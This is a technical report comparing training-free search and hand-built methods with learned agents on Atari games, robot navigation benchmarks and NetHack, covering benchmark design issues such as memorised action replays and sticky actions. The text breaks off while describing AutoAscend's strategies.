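Search was already beating learned agents at Atari 2600 console games in 2013, twelve years before the ARC-AGI-3 preview. Researchers ran the games on an emulator that could return to any earlier moment and always produced the same result from the same moves. Both features help search a great deal. One agent scored well only by storing the best sequence of joystick moves it had found. In a 2017 test, a small random disturbance ruined that agent's scores but hardly changed a trained network's.

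### The Arcade Learning Environment

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2013) introduced software that lets a program play hundreds of Atari games. The agent receives the screen, a 210 × 160 pixel colour image updated 60 times a second, and chooses among 18 joystick actions. Its reward is the change in the game's score. The aim was a single agent that could play dozens of games without game-specific information. Atari games suited this aim because other people had designed them to entertain players, so AI researchers could not have shaped them to favour their own methods.

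The console has no source of random numbers, and the software starts every game from the same state, so an agent that repeats a sequence of moves gets the same game, frame for frame. The software also has commands for saving and restoring the game, which give an agent simulator access.

An agent can't map a whole game. The console's working memory is just 128 bytes, as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, but those 1,024 bits allow up to 2¹⁰²⁴ different states. The agent also has no explicit goal to search for, only a score to increase.

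### Tree search in 2013

Bellemare and colleagues tested two search methods that plan a short way ahead. Before each decision, the agent saves the game, tries out sequences of moves in the emulator, restores the game, and plays the first move of the best sequence it found.

One method was breadth-first search. With 18 actions, there are 104,976 possible sequences of four, so the search reaches only about four actions ahead, or a third of a second of play. In many games the score doesn't change in that time.

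The other method, UCT, tries far fewer sequences but follows each one further. It repeatedly plays forward from the current state, and in states it has seen before, it picks the action with the highest value of

```
average score so far + C × √(ln N / n)
```

where *N* is the number of times the search has been in that state, *n* is the number of times it has tried the action there, and *C* is a constant. If the search has visited a state 100 times, the square root is 0.30 for an action it has tried 50 times and 0.96 for one it has tried five times. UCT therefore spends most of its tries on actions that have paid off but keeps returning to neglected ones. Once it leaves the part of the tree it has stored, it plays at random.

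Search outperformed the best learned agent in 49 of 55 games. The learned agents of 2013 were fairly weak, but they also had a harder task because they had to react to the screen, while the search methods could simulate the results of possible moves before choosing each one.

UCT failed in games where the first points are far away. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a ten-lane road, which takes at least 240 frames of moving up. Six of the joystick actions move it up, six move it down and six do nothing, so random play rarely gets it across, and UCT scored zero. Perturb, one of Bellemare and colleagues' simple baselines, scored higher by repeating one fixed action 95% of the time and acting at random otherwise. (Its reported score is its best rather than its average, which helps it somewhat.)

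### IW(1): keeping only states with something new

Lipovetzky, Ramirez and Geffner (2015), in *Classical Planning with Simulators*, used iterated width, or IW(1), to look much further ahead. IW(1) is a breadth-first search that discards most of the states it reaches. It describes each state by a list of variables and keeps the state only if at least one variable has a value it has not yet had in the search.

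The row game from the start of this report has two variables, the piece's position and the switch setting. The search begins with the piece on square 3 and the switch off:

| State reached | New value | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| square 2, off | position 2 | keep |
| square 4, off | position 4 | keep |
| square 1, on | position 1 and switch on | keep |
| square 5, off | position 5 | keep |
| square 2, on | none | discard |

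Every other move leads back to a state the search has already reached, so the search ends without finding the exit. The route to the exit passes through square 2 with the switch on, and the search discards that state because both values have appeared before, though never together. IW(2) checks for new pairs of values instead, so it would keep this state and find the exit.

However, IW(1) can sometimes be enough for an agent that plans again after every move. If the row game gave a point for turning on the switch, the agent would go there first. It would then start a new search from square 1 with an empty record. Squares 2 to 5 would all count as new, so the search would find the exit.

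In Atari games, the variables are the 128 bytes of memory, each with 256 possible values. IW(1) can keep at most 128 × 256 = 32,768 states, and with 18 actions available in each, it generates at most 589,824. IW(2) could generate more than 19 billion, which is far too many. Because IW(1) discards so many states, it typically looks 6 to 22 seconds ahead.

IW(1) outscored UCT in 31 of 54 games and lost in 19. It also outscored an early version of DeepMind's DQN, the best learned agent at the time, in all seven games for which Lipovetzky and colleagues had scores. DQN trains a neural network to estimate from the screen how many points each action will eventually bring.

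In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), Machado, Bellemare and colleagues later tested DQN on a repeatable emulator, with the same five-minute limit per game. The table compares DQN's scores with those Lipovetzky and colleagues reported for search.

| Game | Breadth-first search | UCT | IW(1) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 2,136 | 290,700 | 153,400 | 3,501 |
| Beam Rider | 694 | 6,625 | 9,108 | 4,687 |
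| Freeway | 0 | 0 | 31 | 32 |
| Seaquest | 288 | 5,132 | 14,272 | 1,397 |
| Space Invaders | 112 | 2,718 | 2,877 | 673 |

### What the planners could do that the learners could not

Lipovetzky and colleagues warn that the planning and learning results are not directly comparable. IW(1) reads the console's memory, while DQN uses only the screen. It's unclear how much this difference matters, since the 2013 learners did better with the screen than with the memory.

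The larger difference is the lookahead. IW(1) and UCT could simulate up to 150,000 frames before each decision, or about 42 minutes of play. A five-minute game has 3,600 decisions, so a planner could simulate up to 540 million frames per game. Researchers usually train DQN on 200 million frames in total, and it then plays without simulation.

Planning was also slow. IW(1) averaged 25 seconds per decision in Seaquest, so a five-minute game takes 25 hours. The planners' scores show what an agent can achieve with an exact copy of the game and plenty of time, but they are little help in judging how well DQN learned.

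### The Brute

Bellemare and colleagues introduced the Brute in a short 2015 follow-up to their original paper. It needs only a game that always starts in the same state and always responds the same way to the same sequence of actions. It doesn't need saved games or access to the console's memory.

The Brute stores every game it has played in a tree. Each node stands for a complete history, meaning all the actions and screens since the start of the game, so two different routes to the same situation end at different nodes. After each game, it works backwards from the end and updates the value of every action it took:

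```
value of action = points gained now + highest known value at the next node
```

An untried action has a value of minus infinity until the agent tries it. If an action earns one point and the best recorded continuation earns five more, the action's value is six. In a repeatable game, one trial per action is enough.

The Brute follows the best sequence it has found so far and occasionally takes a random action. If a random action leads to a higher score, the new sequence replaces the old one. The Brute takes fewer random actions at nodes it has visited often, so it gradually settles on an opening and experiments later in the game.

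Bellemare and colleagues reported that the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games. It did less well in Machado and colleagues' test, where it and the learned agents each played for 50 million frames. It beat DQN by a wide margin in two of the five games, Asterix and Space Invaders, but lost in the other three.

UCT and IW(1) had access to the simulator that DQN lacked, but the Brute did not have this advantage, so comparing it with DQN was fair in that respect. The weakness was in the benchmark, which its designers intended as a measure of general competence at playing games. An agent could get a high score on it by replaying a recorded sequence of actions.

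### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues proposed a simple fix in which the emulator has a 25% chance at every frame of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the agent's new one.

This barely disturbs a player who watches the screen. A new action starts on time in 75% of cases, one frame late in about 19%, and two frames late in about 5%. The average delay is a third of a frame, which is under 6 milliseconds.

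Sticky actions, which make the emulator repeat the previous action with probability 0.25, make replaying a recording very unreliable. If a recorded sequence contains ten changes of action, the chance that all ten happen on time is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. With 50 changes, it is less than one in a million. One late action can alter everything that follows. The Brute's nodes are complete histories, so a single unfamiliar screen puts it in a part of the tree where it has no records.

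Machado and colleagues ran three agents with and without sticky actions. One was Sarsa, an older learning method that they combined with hand-designed descriptions of the screen.

| Game | The Brute | Sarsa | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
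| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost between 62% and 100% of its score. DQN lost at most 11% and did slightly better in two games. Machado and colleagues conclude that sticky actions substantially hurt only the Brute, which is broadly right, although Sarsa lost between 10% and 19% in four of the five games.

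Learned agents can memorise too, so using a neural network doesn't guarantee that an agent responds to what is on the screen. Machado and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Hausknecht and Stone trained neural networks by simulated evolution. Networks evolved in the repeatable games did much worse under mild randomness. Those evolved with some randomness scored lower in the repeatable games but held up better when conditions changed.

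The usual precaution before 2017 was to make the agent do nothing for a random number of moves, up to 30, at the start of each game. This gives at most 31 different openings, and an agent can memorise a sequence for each. It has no effect in Freeway. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would stop memorisation, but it can ruin good play. In Q\*bert, for example, a player who makes one wrong jump off the edge of the pyramid loses a life. With sticky actions, a careful player can release the joystick before landing and will probably be safe.

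Sticky actions do not test for every advantage search can have. IW(1) makes a new plan from the actual state before each decision, so a delayed action doesn't make its records useless. It would probably keep much of its score under sticky actions if it could still save and restore the game. A benchmark meant to exclude this kind of lookahead has to forbid simulator access during the test.

### Go-Explore

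In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of rooms full of traps and may need thousands of actions to earn the first points. IW(1) and UCT both scored zero, as did most early learned agents. *Montezuma's Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) announced that Go-Explore, a method developed at Uber AI Labs, had solved the game. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, gave the full account and reported improved results.

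Ecoffet and colleagues think earlier agents explored badly because they forgot promising places they had visited, and because their random exploratory moves often kept them from getting back to a place when they tried to return. Go-Explore avoids both problems by storing places in an archive and returning to them reliably.

Because there are far too many states to store, the method groups similar ones into cells. It shrinks each frame to a tiny greyscale picture, for example 11 × 8 pixels with eight shades, and puts frames that now look identical in the same cell. For each cell, the archive holds one saved game and the best sequence of moves that leads there. The search then repeats four steps:

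1. It picks a cell from the archive at random, favouring promising ones.
2. It restores the saved game for that cell.
3. It takes up to 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time so that the player keeps moving in one direction for a while.
4. It adds any new cells to the archive. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score or by a shorter route, it replaces the old entry.

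Go-Explore's first phase needs no neural network. Ecoffet and colleagues compare its archive to the frontier of a classical search algorithm. Go-Explore can return to an archived state by restoring it directly, while the ARC-AGI-3 graph agent has to play its way back to its frontier. Because the game is repeatable, Go-Explore could also return by replaying the stored moves, but it solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge 45 times faster by restoring the state.

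This phase produces a recording, like the Brute's. In a second phase, Go-Explore uses such recordings as demonstrations to train a network that can cope with randomness. The training follows a method from OpenAI's *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration*. The network first practises from a state near the end of a demonstration. When it succeeds often enough, training moves the starting point back a little, and this repeats until the network can play from the beginning. The final agent is a learned agent, but it learned from routes that a training-free search found.

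In the published version, Ecoffet and colleagues trained and tested the networks with sticky actions. Go-Explore averaged 43,791 points on Montezuma's Revenge without knowledge of the game. The best earlier agent tested the same way scored 11,618, and an average human player scored 4,753.

Another version defined the cells using knowledge of the game instead of a shrunken frame. Small hand-written programs read the player's position, room, level and keys from the screen. With these cells, the average score rose to 1,731,645, above the human record of about 1.2 million. The network's input was still only the screen.

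The difference shows how much a few well-chosen variables can help a search. Frames can look different only because an enemy has moved, or look similar even though the player holds a key in just one of them. But knowledge of the game doesn't explain the score by itself, since another exploration method that used the same description of the game reached only 12,240.

### The dispute over restoring state

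Uber's first announcement of Go-Explore drew criticism within a day. In *Quick Opinions on Go-Explore*, Irpan (2018) liked the idea of returning to a place before exploring from it but questioned whether Uber had solved the benchmark.

One of his objections was that Uber's agents had faced only random delays at the start of the game, while the agent they were compared with had faced sticky actions. In the original test, Go-Explore averaged 469,209 points with game knowledge and 35,410 without. When Lehman and colleagues added sticky actions without retraining the networks, the averages fell to 72,543 and 19,540. (Their note gives these two numbers in the opposite order, presumably by mistake.) After retraining with sticky actions, the averages rose to 281,264 and 33,836. The original test had made the agents look much more robust than they were, but even the lowest of these scores beat the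 earlier record of 11,347.

Irpan cared more about the training, in which Go-Explore had found its routes by restoring saved games, something the agents it was competing against never did. He distinguished two kinds of benchmark. With chess or self-driving cars, people want a solution by any means. Other benchmarks are easy if an agent can use everything about them, so researchers deliberately withhold something to develop methods that also work elsewhere. He put most reinforcement learning benchmarks closer to the second kind, and restoring an earlier state is impossible in many of the problems they represent.

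He also doubted that a solution found in a repeatable world can always be made robust later. In his example, an archer can aim at a tiny target worth 100 points or a larger one worth 50. Without wind, the tiny target is better, so the search will choose it. In strong, unpredictable wind, no amount of training will make the archer hit it reliably, so the larger target would have been better.

Lehman and colleagues replied that many real problems, such as training robots, already come with a simulator, and that how an agent found its solution does not matter if the final agent is reliable. They accepted that some agents have to learn directly in an unpredictable world, and proposed separate benchmarks for the two situations. They acknowledged that they had not yet tested Go-Explore with randomness during training.

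The later results partly answer the archery objection. Ecoffet and colleagues say the problem was not a major obstacle in their experiments, and in several games the trained networks scored higher than the recordings they had learned from. In Gravitar, however, the score fell from 13,385 to 7,588, and in Venture from 3,074 to 2,281. Some recorded routes may have depended on perfect timing, which would explain these drops, but they could have other causes.

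### Returning with a learned policy

Ecoffet and colleagues answered the objection to restoring state with a version of Go-Explore that never restores it. This version trains a network to reach any cell in the archive, guiding it through the cells along the best known route. It explores with randomness on from the start, so it doesn't need the second phase.

Without restoring saved games, Go-Explore averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge, about eight times the earlier record. When it could restore them, it scored about 18 times as much, or 1.7 million points. Simulator access therefore seems to account for most of the 1.7 million points but not for Go-Explore's lead over earlier agents.

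The network also helped the agent explore. At the end of each return trip, the agent either acted at random or used the network to head for further cells, with equal probability. By the end of training, it had discovered over four times as many cells using the network as it had by acting at random. An agent that has learned to jump over one skull can use the same skill in other rooms, whereas random search has to find the right moves again each time.

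Ecoffet and colleagues tested this version only with cells based on knowledge of the game. Their results answer the objection to restoring state, but they don't show that Go-Explore can work with neither saved games nor game knowledge.

### Atari agents in 2026

In 2015, DQN beat the human reference score in 29 of 49 games. By 2020, learned agents had passed the average human score in every game of the benchmark. DeepMind's Agent57 passed it in every game, playing mostly repeatable versions. With sticky actions, Go-Explore passed it at about the same time in the 11 hardest games, and other agents had already passed it in the rest. The average human score is well below expert level in some games. On Montezuma's Revenge, it is 4,753, while Lehman and colleagues cite an average of 34,900 for expert players.

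These agents needed an enormous amount of play. Go-Explore processed 30 billion frames, about 16 years of continuous play. Current research aims for good results with much less. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) trains an agent called Wayfarer on 200 million frames per game, using a single copy of the game. It tests Wayfarer on ten games in which progress has been especially slow. The tests use sticky actions and all 18 joystick actions, and they give the agent no information about remaining lives.

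Many of these rules come from Machado and colleagues, but not everyone who reports an Atari score uses the same rules. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) points out that most agents reach the emulator through additional software libraries, which have their own settings. Two agents can therefore play the same game under different conditions, and this may not be obvious from their scores.

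Agents still find ways to score that the games' designers did not intend. *JAXtari* (2026), a fast remake of the Atari benchmark for modern graphics processors, reports that agents find the same shortcuts in the remake as in the original.

Researchers now also use Atari games to test general models. *AtariBench* (2026) tests vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on 20 fast-paced games. The emulator pauses while the model computes its next action, as it did for IW(1), so the scores don't show whether a model could play in real time.

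## Robot navigation: a hand-built explorer against agents trained on millions of steps

The Atari planners could save the game and try moves before choosing one. A robot in an unfamiliar building can't do that, and it sees only what is in front of its camera. Even so, hand-written mapping and exploration rules have beaten trained agents in several navigation tests. In one case, the result reversed three months later, when another team trained its agents for 15 times as many steps.

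### Going to the nearest edge of the map

Brian Yamauchi published frontier-based exploration in 1997. The robot divides the floor into small cells and marks each one as free, occupied or unknown. The frontier is the boundary between free cells and unknown ones. The robot then repeats four steps:

1. It scans its surroundings and updates the map.
2. It finds every free cell that touches an unknown cell and groups neighbouring ones into regions.
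3. It plans a path through free cells to the nearest region that is large enough to matter.
4. It goes there and starts again, until it can reach no more frontiers.

The web page *Frontier-Based Exploration* shows a Nomad 200 robot using the method to explore a real office. The rule is the same as going to the nearest untried action in a state graph, except that one look can reveal a whole room, so the robot doesn't have to visit every cell.

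In this small map, R is the robot, dots are free cells, # is a wall, and F marks the frontiers:

```
?????????????
##F########??
#....R....F??
###########??
```

The doorway on the left is four steps away and the end of the corridor is five, so the robot goes to the doorway. It finds a small room with no other exit:

```
#####????????
#...#????????
##R########??
#.........F??
###########??
```

The only remaining frontier is now nine steps away. If the robot is looking for a chair two steps beyond that frontier, it walks 4 + 9 + 2 = 15 steps in all, while the shortest route was 7.

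Researchers usually report two numbers. The success rate is the share of runs in which the robot stops close enough to the target. Success weighted by path length (SPL), on which ARC-AGI-3's RHAE is modeled, scores each successful run as the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken, and each failure as zero. The search for the chair scores 7/15, or 47%. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018), which proposed SPL, considered 50% a good score in reasonably complex buildings that the agent had never seen. SPL ignores time spent turning on the spot, and *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) warns against comparing it between datasets with very different path lengths.

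### The classical pipeline wins at five million steps

In point-goal navigation, the robot has to reach a point whose distance and direction it always knows. It therefore doesn't need the frontier rule, but it still has to find a way around the walls.

*Benchmarking Classic and Learned Navigation in Complex 3D Environments* (Mishkin, Dosovitskiy and Koltun, 2019) presents a classical pipeline with four parts. The first estimates the robot's position by tracking recognisable points from one image to the next. The second uses a depth camera, which measures distances, to mark obstacles on a grid of 10 cm cells. The third plans the shortest route to the goal, treating unknown cells as free, and replans whenever the map changes. The last converts the route into turns and forward moves. The pipeline has no neural network, although Mishkin and colleagues tuned some of its thresholds on the training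 buildings.

Their learned agent was a network that predicted how each action would change the distance and direction to the goal. They trained it for 5 million steps, equivalent to 5.8 days of real-time experience. Both agents received colour and depth images and had 500 actions per run.

In Matterport3D, a collection of scanned real buildings, the pipeline reached the goal in 75% of runs, with an SPL of 70.2%. The trained agent reached it in 47%, with an SPL of 45.5%. A person using only small colour images reached it in 95.3%, with an SPL of 86.7%.

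The trained agent's SPL was barely higher than the 40.9% scored by a program that ignored its cameras and headed straight for the goal. But the hand-built pipeline depended heavily on its depth camera. With colour images alone, its position tracking kept failing and its SPL fell to 4.7%, while the trained agent still scored 37.4%.

Mishkin and colleagues suggested that their agent might have done badly because it lacked a suitable memory or had not trained for long enough. They had tried training for 8 to 10 million steps without significant improvement, which could have suggested that the agent had reached its limit.

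### Seventy-five million steps, then 2.5 billion

In *Habitat*, Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019) introduced a simulator that produced thousands of images per second, compared with about a hundred for the one Mishkin and colleagues had used. This let them train agents for 75 million steps, using a standard reinforcement learning method, PPO, and a network with memory. They compared these agents with the same classical pipeline on Matterport3D and Gibson, a set of smaller scanned buildings.

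The hand-built pipeline was far ahead at first. The agent with a depth camera caught up after about 10 million training steps on Gibson and 30 million on Matterport3D, and it kept improving. Savva and colleagues note that if they had stopped training at 5 million steps, they would also have concluded that the classical method was better.

| Test | Training steps | Trained agent: success | Trained agent: SPL | Pipeline: success | Pipeline: SPL |
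|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mishkin and colleagues, Matterport3D | 5 million | 47% | 45.5% | 75% | 70.2% |
| Savva and colleagues, Matterport3D | 75 million | 69% | 54% | 47% | 39% |
| Savva and colleagues, Gibson | 75 million | 89% | 79% | 62% | 51% |

The pipeline's SPL on Matterport3D was 31 points lower in the second study, so the extra training can't explain the whole reversal. Savva and colleagues had made the test harder by removing most runs that needed only a nearly straight path. They also kept the pipeline's original settings, which Mishkin and colleagues had tuned for a different simulator. The pipeline might have stayed ahead for longer with retuning.

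The learning curves are better evidence, because along each curve only the amount of training changes. They show that how much training an agent needs to overtake the pipeline depends on its sensors. The table gives results for the agent that used depth alone. An agent with both colour and depth, the same inputs as the pipeline, led the pipeline by only 3 points on Matterport3D after 75 million steps. When Savva and colleagues extended training to 800 million steps, its lead grew to 16 points.

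An agent's score depends on the buildings it trained in as well as the number of training steps. After 75 million steps each, a depth-sensing agent trained on Gibson scored 68% on Matterport3D, while one trained on Matterport3D scored 54%. Savva and colleagues think Gibson's smaller buildings helped because the agent reached the goal by chance more often early in training, which gave it more successes to learn from.

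In *DD-PPO*, Wijmans, Kadian and colleagues (2019) trained an agent for 2.5 billion steps, or about 80 years of experience at one step per second. This took less than three days on 64 graphics processors. Their best agent reached the goal in 98.0% of test runs on Gibson, with an SPL of 94.8%. The agent reached 90% of peak performance after 100 million steps but kept improving until at least a billion. More training buildings and a larger network also helped.

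An agent can reach an SPL of 94.8% only if it makes almost no wrong turns. The classical pipeline treats unknown space as free, so the robot often has to enter a dead end to discover it. Wijmans and colleagues think their agent had learned regularities in building layouts, which would let it guess the right way before it had seen the whole route. Better search could not supply that knowledge, because the robot's map has no information about rooms it hasn't seen.

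The same amount of training achieved very little on a harder version of the task. Without a depth camera or exact position data, the agent had an SPL of 0% after 100 million steps and 15% after 2.5 billion.

A comparison at a single training budget shows little about which method is better, because the learned agent's score changes with training while the pipeline's stays fixed. In Savva and colleagues' experiments, the pipeline beats the learned agent on both sets of buildings, Gibson and Matterport3D, at 5 million training steps. At 20 million steps it loses on Gibson but wins on Matterport3D, and at 75 million it loses on both. The result at 5 million steps is useful to someone who can't train an agent for longer, but it is a poor guide to what learning can achieve.

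### CoW: finding an object by name

A robot that has to find "a plant" doesn't know where to go, so it needs to explore as well as recognise the target. In *CoWs on Pasture*, Gadre, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) combined the frontier rule with existing image-recognition models to make CoW, short for CLIP on Wheels. CLIP is a model trained on 400 million captioned images to judge how well an image matches a piece of text.

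CoW builds a map from its depth camera and repeatedly walks to the nearest frontier. As it explores, it uses CLIP to look for the target in each image and marks likely locations on the map. When a location's score passes a threshold, CoW walks there and stops. Other versions replace CLIP with an object detector that also accepts any text.

Only CoW's exploration is training-free. Its recognition depends on fitted parameters, and Gadre and colleagues tuned its thresholds on labelled images from each simulator's training buildings.

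On Matterport3D, CoW had an SPL of 4.9%. SemanticNav-ZSON, an agent trained for 500 million steps, had an SPL of 4.8% but found the object more often, in 15.3% of runs. Both agents scored poorly. SemanticNav-ZSON was also trained on a different task, finding the place shown in a photograph, and the researchers replaced the photograph with an object's name only at test time.

CoW did better on RoboTHOR, a set of simulated apartments. When the target was one of four types of object, it succeeded in 23.7% of runs, compared with 8.1% for EmbCLIP-ZSON, which had trained for 60 million steps on other types of object. But on the complete RoboTHOR test, the best version of CoW succeeded in 27.5% of runs, compared with 66.4% for an agent trained for the task with full supervision.

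To test exploration separately, Gadre and colleagues kept the same object detector and changed only the explorer. They trained two networks, rewarding them for visiting new places:

| Explorer | Navigation training | Success on RoboTHOR | SPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest frontier | None | 26.7% | 16.9% |
| Network trained in RoboTHOR | 60 million steps | 20.9% | 13.1% |
| Network trained in Habitat | 60 million steps | 20.4% | 9.8% |

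This is a fairer test of the frontier rule than the comparison between complete agents. However, it covers only one training budget, and the point-goal results show how much the budget can matter.

### Stubborn: an even simpler explorer

*Stubborn* (Luo, Yue and colleagues, 2022) replaced the frontier rule with a cruder one. The robot heads for one corner of a square region around it until it can find no path, then tries the next corner clockwise. The researchers reasoned that a robot that keeps going in one direction would waste less time moving back and forth.

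One test measured how often each explorer brought the target into clear view, using the simulator's own object labels to rule out recognition errors. Stubborn did so in 67% of runs. The nearest-frontier rule and SemExp, a trained agent that had won the 2020 Habitat object-navigation challenge, both did so in 58%. The margins of error are about six points each way, so Stubborn's lead is not certain. Much of the lead also came from its rules for getting past obstacles, and without them Stubborn dropped to 54%.

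SemExp was supposed to use the objects it saw as clues so that, for example, it wouldn't look for a refrigerator in a bathroom. Luo and colleagues tested this by scrambling the object labels on its map, and its success rate fell only from 56.5% to 54.7%. When they told its exploration planner to look for the wrong object, the rate was 55.0%. SemExp had learned to explore, but it seems to have made almost no use of the objects it recognised, which a comparison of final scores would not have revealed.

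In the 2021 challenge's test, Stubborn succeeded in 23.7% of runs with an SPL of 9.8%. SemExp had 17.9% and 7.1%, and the 2021 winner, EEAux, had 23.7% and 6.2%. Only Habitat-Web, which learned by imitating people, did better on both measures, with 27.8% and 9.9%. Luo and colleagues don't list how much training the other agents had. Stubborn's recognition system was also trained, on 100,000 images from Matterport3D, and a small classifier that double-checked the target was trained on Stubborn's earlier runs.

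Recognition was still the main problem, and false detections caused 45% of Stubborn's failures. A robot that needs 100 steps to reach its target has 99 earlier chances to stop at the wrong object. If its detector were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would avoid a false alarm in only 37% of runs.

Trained explorers sometimes beat the frontier rule. *Navigating to Objects in the Real World* (2022) describes a search for a toilet in which a robot with a trained explorer needed 74 steps, while one using the frontier rule had not found it after 200. In another run, the robot using the frontier rule was slightly faster, taking 108 steps to the trained robot's 122. The trained robot used a modular system, in which learned parts handle separate jobs such as choosing where to explore. *Building Intelligent Autonomous Navigation Agents* (2021) reports that such systems consistently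 beat both classical methods and single networks that do everything.

### Letting a model choose the frontier

In the small map above, the robot went to the doorway first because it was one step closer. A person looking for a bed would have gone the other way if they had seen a tiled floor and a sink through the doorway. *VLFM* (2023) gives the robot this kind of judgement. It still finds frontiers on a map, but a vision-language model scores how promising each area looks for the target, and the robot goes to the frontier with the highest score instead of the nearest.

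This approach has improved quickly. On HM3D, a newer collection of scanned homes, *Think, Remember, Navigate* (2025) lists VLFM with a success rate of 52.5% and an SPL of 30.4%. In July 2026, *SkillNav* (2026) reported 69.7% and 39.3% after removing some faulty runs from the test. On the second version of the HM3D test, *SkillNav* reached 75.9% and 43.2%, and *HAM-VLN* (2026) reached 79.7% and 43.2%.

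These papers call their agents training-free or zero-shot, meaning that they had no training on this navigation task, but their vision-language models have learned a great deal about homes from other data. Only the map and the list of places to explore come from Yamauchi's method.

Even the robot's movement may involve a trained network. *ViTL* (2026) uses one trained for point-goal navigation to reach each frontier. *Schrödinger's Navigator* (2025) instead uses the simulator's shortest-path follower in its HM3D tests, so the agent doesn't have to work out how to get around obstacles.

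Agents trained for the task were still competitive in 2025. *HyPerNav* (2025) reports that PIRLNav, which learned from 77,000 human demonstrations in HM3D homes, succeeded slightly more often than HyPerNav's own training-free agent but took less efficient routes. *Room-Mediated Co-occurrence for Zero-Shot Object-Centric Semantic Navigation via Frontier Scoring* (2026) found the same pattern with a weaker frontier-based agent, which succeeded in 53.9% of runs. By July 2026, *SkillNav* and *HAM-VLN* had outperformed the trained agents in their comparisons on both success rate and route efficiency. But these comparisons give only one result for each trained agent, so they don't show whether more training would make it outperform the training-free agents again.

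Scores are also hard to compare between papers. *Bridging the 2D-3D Gap* (2026) reports a 63.6% success rate for VLFM, 11 points higher than the figure above, possibly because it used a different version of the test. It also requires the robot to stop within 0.3 metres of the target, while many other papers allow one metre.

It's unclear how much of the recent progress comes from choosing better frontiers, since recognition has improved too. *Hierarchical Fast-Slow ReAct Agent for Zero-Shot Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) removed parts of its agent one at a time. Removing the model's deliberation lowered success on HM3D by 3.4 percentage points, about as much as removing the map of recognised objects.

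Training still gives an advantage when the robot has to follow directions through a building. On R2R, a standard test of this, *HAM-VLN*'s agent came close enough to the goal at some point in 78.7% of runs, more than any trained agent in the comparison. But the best trained agents stopped in the right place more often and took shorter routes, which the paper attributes to shortcuts they had learned.

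## NetHack: hand-written experts in a game that cannot be memorised

In the cases so far, an agent's record of earlier attempts stayed useful because the game or building did not change between attempts. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, creates a new dungeon for every game, and the game ends when the hero dies. Training-free programs still beat neural networks by a wide margin in a 2021 contest, mainly because their programmers had built a lot of knowledge of the game into them. None of them won a full game, but a language model did in September 2026.

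### Why recorded routes fail

To win NetHack, the player must descend about 50 levels, take the Amulet of Yendor, carry it back up and offer it to the hero's god. Players call this ascending. AI agents usually play through software that *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) introduced. The paper argues that games with newly generated levels are a promising way to test whether an agent can handle situations it has never met.

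The player sees only one level at a time, many objects have hidden properties, and attacks hit or miss by chance. Games are also very long. *Dungeons and Data* (2022), which describes a large collection of NetHack games, puts them at ten to a hundred times the length of games of StarCraft II, a strategy game used in earlier AI research.

A graph of whole game states would be useless in NetHack because an agent would almost never see the same state twice. In a room with 50 squares, the hero and three different monsters can stand in 50 × 49 × 48 × 47 arrangements, or about 5.5 million, and each arrangement includes many states because the hero's health, hunger and possessions also vary. Even if a state does recur, the same action can have a different result, since an attack that hit last time may miss.

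Recorded routes are no better, because NetHack puts the stairs, monsters and treasure in new places every game. The moves that won one game would probably fail in the next. In Atari, sticky actions upset the timing of moves, but the game is otherwise the same every time.

Search still works on a simpler description of the game. Walls mostly stay in place while the hero is on a level, so an agent that records only the layout can explore the level by going to the nearest unexplored part, as Yamauchi's robot did. But the agent can't decide from the layout alone whether to fight what it finds.

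### The 2021 contest

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a contest between hand-written programs and trained networks. There were separate prizes for "symbolic" agents, which used no neural network, and "neural" agents, which made substantial use of one. The contest drew 483 entrants and 631 submissions.

Agents could use all 113 keyboard commands but could interact with the game only through the official software. The organisers controlled the starting conditions and rotated the hero's role, so an agent had to play strong fighters such as the Valkyrie as well as weak characters such as the Tourist. In the final test, each submission played 4,096 games in about a day, or one every 21 seconds on average, which ruled out very slow methods.

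The organisers ranked agents by games won, then by median score, then by mean score. No agent won a game, so median score determined the ranking. AutoAscend, a hand-written program, came first with a median of 5,300 points, nearly three times that of the best neural entry. The NetHack Challenge, the organisers' earlier report, says symbolic agents took the first three places overall and neural agents took the next three.

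The best neural entry, RAPH, was also largely hand-written. It used a trained network when a monster was near and fixed rules otherwise. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a more than fourfold gap between symbolic and neural agents, presumably because the comparison left out RAPH.

It is unclear whether too little training explains the gap. The Kakao Brain team, which built the best fully neural entry, trained each of its networks for 10 billion steps, four times as many as the agent that nearly solved point-goal navigation. It also trained special networks for five of the harder roles. But NetHack is a far bigger task than navigating a building, so even 10 billion steps may not have been enough.

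### How AutoAscend plays

AutoAscend keeps a detailed record of the current game, including maps of levels the hero has left, the positions of monsters, and what it knows about each item. It then chooses among strategies, which are pieces of code for particular kinds of behaviour. Each strategy has a condition for when it should start, and a more urgent one can interrupt one that is already running. In simplified form:

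```
emergency healing    if the hero's health is dangerously low
combat               if a hostile monster is in view
exploration          otherwise
```

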